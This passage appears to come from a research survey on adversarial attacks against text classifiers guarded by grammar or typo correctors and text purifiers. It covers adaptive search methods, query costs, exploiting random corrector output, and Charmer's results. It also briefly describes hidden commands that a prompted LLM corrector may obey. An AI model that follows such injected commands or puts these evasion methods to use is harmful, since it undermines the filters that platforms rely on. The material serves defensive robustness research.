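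The percentages don't apply directly to a language model that corrects grammar, because these edits aren't synonym swaps and the sanitiser is a fixed program. Unlike the sanitiser, a prompted corrector can respond to changes its designer never listed. It loses some of this flexibility when the prompt describes a particular kind of tampering, as with the follow-up prompt that Lin and colleagues wrote after seeing which symbols LLAMOS had missed.

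A defence for sentiment classifiers shows a similar pattern with word swaps. *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact* (Enhos, Wein and Alfeld, 2025) builds a dictionary of substitutions that had often changed a classifier's label, then uses it both to attack film reviews and to reverse attacks. After reversal, the F1 score was 99.4 against the paper's own attack, which uses the same dictionary. It was 97.4 against TextFooler, a version of which supplied the substitutions, and 88.4 against PWWS, which draws on a different source of synonyms.

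### From a fixed attack to an adaptive one

A fixed attack searches for a text x′ with f(x′) ≠ y and only later meets the corrector. An adaptive attack searches for one with

f(g(x′)) ≠ y.

In both cases, x′ has to mean the same as the original x to a human reader, but the corrected text g(x′) doesn't have to, because it is only used to choose a label.

An adaptive attacker can use text that the classifier would label correctly without correction. For example, the classifier might recognise "this track is sick" as praise, but mislabel it after the corrector misreads the slang and rewrites the sentence. A search against the classifier alone would not find such wordings, so tests with fixed attacks can't show how common they are.

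When a defence corrects only the texts that a detector flags as suspicious, an attacker can succeed in two ways, and the defender has to prevent both. The attacker can find an x′ that the detector passes and the classifier mislabels, in which case the corrector never runs. The attacker can also find an x′ that the detector flags but the classifier still mislabels after correction.

Some attacks on neural networks use gradients, which measure how a tiny change in the input would alter the output. Gradients are hard to calculate through a corrector that writes whole words, and an outsider can't calculate them through a commercial API. An attacker can search without gradients by submitting a candidate text and using the result to choose the next one. This lets the attacker treat the corrector and classifier as a single unknown system.

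TextFooler, for example, would need only one change. When it ranks the words, the importance of the word w becomes

I(w) = s(g(x), y) − s(g(x∖w), y),

where s is the classifier's score for a label and x∖w is the text without w. The later steps stay the same, except that every candidate also goes through g. The ranking may become less reliable, because deleting one word can lead a paraphraser to reword the rest of the sentence.

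Attackers can work with less information than TextFooler needs. *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (Bethany, Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on fact-checking systems that search for evidence and then judge whether a claim is true. The attacker saw only the final verdict, true or false, and had ten queries per claim. It couldn't tell whether an attempt had failed at the search or at the judgement, just as an attacker facing a corrector can't tell whether the corrector or the classifier stopped an attempt.

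One language model rewrote the claim, and another revised its instructions after each failure. Against modern systems, this attack succeeded on 19.95–40.34% of claims. Older attacks that change words or characters need scores, so they had to use substitute models, and they succeeded on at most 3.90%. Rewriting without revising the instructions succeeded on 14.55–35.92% of claims, so the rewriting itself accounted for most of the attack's success. The attack also rejected ungrammatical rewrites, so a grammar corrector would have little to fix.

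Bethany and colleagues then designed a cleaning step specifically for these attacks, targeting the complicated sentences and hedging they had found in successful rewrites. It reduced attack success by 65.18% on the system where it worked best.

### What the search costs

Every query in an adaptive attack runs the corrector as well as the classifier. Enhos and colleagues compared how many queries several word-level attacks needed against BERT, without a corrector, on IMDb film reviews. The last column shows how many corrector calls the same number of queries would require if the system voted over three rewrites.

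| Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Corrector calls with three rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhos and colleagues | 99.70% | 27.49 | 82 |
| E2A | 99.36% | 39.26 | 118 |
| TextFooler | 99.01% | 106.73 | 320 |
| TextBugger | 91.85% | 734.83 | 2,204 |
| PWWS | 97.39% | 1,438.79 | 4,316 |

The 27.49-query average excludes the work of building the dictionary and learning from 2,000 earlier attacks on the same classifier. An attacker can avoid practising on the target by building the dictionary with a similar model. With a dictionary built this way, the attack averaged 31.22 queries and succeeded 97.73% of the time.

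A corrector would probably raise these numbers. The five English teachers who read the altered reviews usually recognised the original opinion, but they often called the wording "clunky" or "grammatically awkward", and a language model tends to replace wording like that. To adapt, an attacker would have to rebuild the dictionary with the corrector in place and keep only the substitutions that survive correction. Building the original dictionary involved scoring about 250,000 word pairs, which took less than an hour on one graphics processor. Rebuilding it with a large language model as the corrector would add at least 250,000 model calls.

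When an attacker queries a live platform, the platform pays to run the corrector, so a long search for wording that evades the classifier costs the defender money. But the platform can limit the number of queries and look for accounts that submit many versions of the same text. An attacker who runs a private copy of the system avoids that scrutiny, but pays for every call and has to guess which corrector and prompt the platform uses.

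Random output from the corrector makes the attacker's search harder. Let q be the probability, over the corrector's random choices, that x′ gets the wrong label. One query shows only whether the attack worked that time. If q is 0.5, an estimate from 10 queries has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 10), or about 0.16, so the attacker can't reliably tell that text from one where q is 0.6. Reducing the error to 0.05 takes 100 queries per text, and a search has to compare many candidates.

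But randomness also helps an attacker who can submit the same text repeatedly. If each submission succeeds with probability q, the chance that at least one of r submissions succeeds is 1 − (1 − q)^r. A text that works 20% of the time has a 67% chance of getting through at least once in five tries. The platform can prevent this by reusing its first answer for each text, or by setting the corrector to always choose the most likely word. The second option also removes the noise that hinders the attacker's search.

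### How Charmer beat a typo corrector

The Charmer attack shows how much a defence's apparent strength can depend on the limits its designers place on the attacker. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the attack, which inserts, deletes or replaces one character at a time. For each edit, it first finds the positions where a change does the most damage, then tries every available character there and keeps the most harmful result.

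The Charmer attack was tested on a BERT classifier of SST-2 film reviews, protected by the word recogniser of Pruthi and colleagues, which corrects the text first. Charmer searched for edits that would fool the recogniser and classifier together. Pruthi and colleagues had assumed that an attacker would follow five rules: alter no word more than once, keep each word's first character, keep its last character, leave words of fewer than four characters unchanged, and use only lowercase English letters. The table shows how often Charmer succeeded with all five rules in force, with one lifted, and with none.

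| Rules for the attacker | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| All five rules | 70.34% |
| May alter the same word again | 74.09% |
| May alter words of fewer than four characters | 74.61% |
| May change a word's last character | 93.91% |
| May change a word's first character | 98.58% |
| May use other characters | 99.22% |
| No rules | 100.00% |

Of the three rules for the attacker that mattered most, two protect each word's first and last letters, the only letters whose positions the corrector uses. Allowing only lowercase letters also stopped the attacker from adding a space, which splits a word in two and gives the corrector new first and last letters to misread.

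The rules were meant to keep every word recognisable, since people read a word easily when its first and last letters are in place. Abad Rocamora and colleagues reply that readers can understand a sentence even if they can't recognise one of its words. This is less convincing for a very short review, where the altered word may be the only one that expresses the opinion, so some of the successful attacks may not be valid adversarial examples.

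Without the rules, the corrector did not make the classifier harder to fool. Charmer needed an average of 1.28 edits with the corrector and 1.47 without it. The corrector also lowered accuracy on unattacked reviews from 92.43% to 88.53%. With all the rules in place, accuracy was about 26% under attack by Charmer, which could make up to ten edits, compared with the 68–75% that Pruthi and colleagues had measured against an attacker who could change one character per review.

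The same experiment tested another defence, which assigns one code to each group of similarly spelt words and trains the classifier on the codes. With the rules in force, Charmer succeeded against it only 0.96% of the time. Allowing characters other than lowercase letters was enough to raise that to 98.09%.

A large language model would probably handle an extra space or a changed first letter better than this small recogniser, because it can use more of the sentence. The search would also take far more computation. An SST-2 review has on average about 214 positions where Charmer can make a change, and the attack tests each of them before trying every character at the best 20. With an alphabet of 50 characters plus the option to delete, each edit takes more than 1,200 queries. A faster version that tries only the best position would need about 265. Without a corrector, the faster version also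 fooled BERT on every SST-2 review that BERT had labelled correctly.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues consider adversarial training more promising than typo correction. Training BERT on texts altered by Charmer reduced the success rate of single-edit attacks from 64.02% to 20.34%, but it also reduced accuracy on ordinary reviews from 92.43% to 87.20%. The training did not protect against TextFooler, which still succeeded about 95% of the time.

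### Attacks on the corrector itself

An attacker can also try to make a grammar corrector overlook errors. *Beyond Hard Samples* cites work from 2020 in which grammar correction models were quite vulnerable to adversarial examples when the attacker had full access to them.

Raina and Gales (2022), in *Gender Bias and Universal Substitution Adversarial Attacks on Grammatical Error Correction Systems*, tested an attack that can be used without access to its target. The target was Gramformer, the grammar tool in Garlapati and colleagues' defence. They were concerned with cheating in language tests, where a candidate can gain by making the tool correct less if the test counts corrections.

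One attack uses a short, fixed list of word replacements that reduce the number of corrections. The list contains the best replacements found by searching one set of learners' essays, and a candidate could memorise it and apply it to any sentence. On two other sets of essays, among the sentences that contained a listed word, the average number of corrections fell from 2.665 to 2.512 and from 2.554 to 2.437.

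These are reductions of about 6% and 5%, so Gramformer still made most of its corrections. The replacements also often spoil the meaning. One changes "life" to "metamorphosis", which would work poorly for disguising a review or a spam message. Raina and Gales also found that replacing male pronouns and titles with female ones reduced corrections by 7.2% on the first set of essays, but that is a difference of six corrections in only 40 sentences.

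The experiment doesn't show whether the missed corrections would have changed a classifier's label. It also used the same list of replacements for every sentence. An attacker who searched for the best replacement in each text might hide more errors, but would need access to the corrector or a copy of it.

A prompted language model may also follow commands hidden in the attacker's text, because it reads that text alongside the developer's instructions. When Sultana and colleagues tested such commands on classifiers, the commands succeeded on 38–100% of messages with Llama 3 70B, depending on the dataset, but on at most 5.81% with GPT-4o, which OpenAI trained to put the developer's instructions first. A corrector that followed a hidden command could return any text the attacker wanted, and the classifier would then label that text. A dedicated tool such as Gramformer should be much less vulnerable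 because it doesn't take free-form instructions.

*Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan, 2024) found that a paraphrase defence for chatbots stopped nearly all fixed attacks but failed against attackers who knew about the defence.

### The missing adaptive tests

Alotaibi and Ahmed reported in June 2026 that no published adaptive attack had yet broken MaskPure or DiffuseDef, the two main text purifiers based on adding and removing noise. They see this as a gap in testing, since few people have tried. DiffuseDef works inside the classifier, cleaning up the numbers that represent the text before the final layer assigns a label.

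The history of DiffPure, a similar defence, is a good reason for caution. It became the standard purifier for image classifiers, and researchers then broke it with an attack that calculated gradients through the entire purification process, working in segments to limit memory use. In one test, this lowered accuracy under attack by 20% on a collection of small images and by 10% on a larger one.

In the published tests of MaskPure, TextFooler had access to the whole system, but nobody had adapted its search to the voting. An attacker running a private copy of the system could adapt the search to score each candidate wording by how many of the 11 refilled copies get the wrong label.

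The survey does not cover prompted correctors, and the published tests of them have the same gap. Jiang and colleagues call their GPT-4o vote resilient to adaptive attacks but did not run one, and in the LLAMOS contest the attacker never checked which edits would survive the next correction. Nobody appears to have published a search for word swaps that still fool a classifier after a language model has corrected only the grammar.

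The most relevant results come from correctors smaller or simpler than a large language model, which the attacker could query while searching for a successful attack. Attacks still succeeded against ATINTER and back-translation. The spelling corrector for robot instructions was more resistant, but it chose from only a short list of words. A large language model might resist such searches better than any of these correctors because it understands more of the text, but its greater freedom to change the text could also make it more vulnerable.
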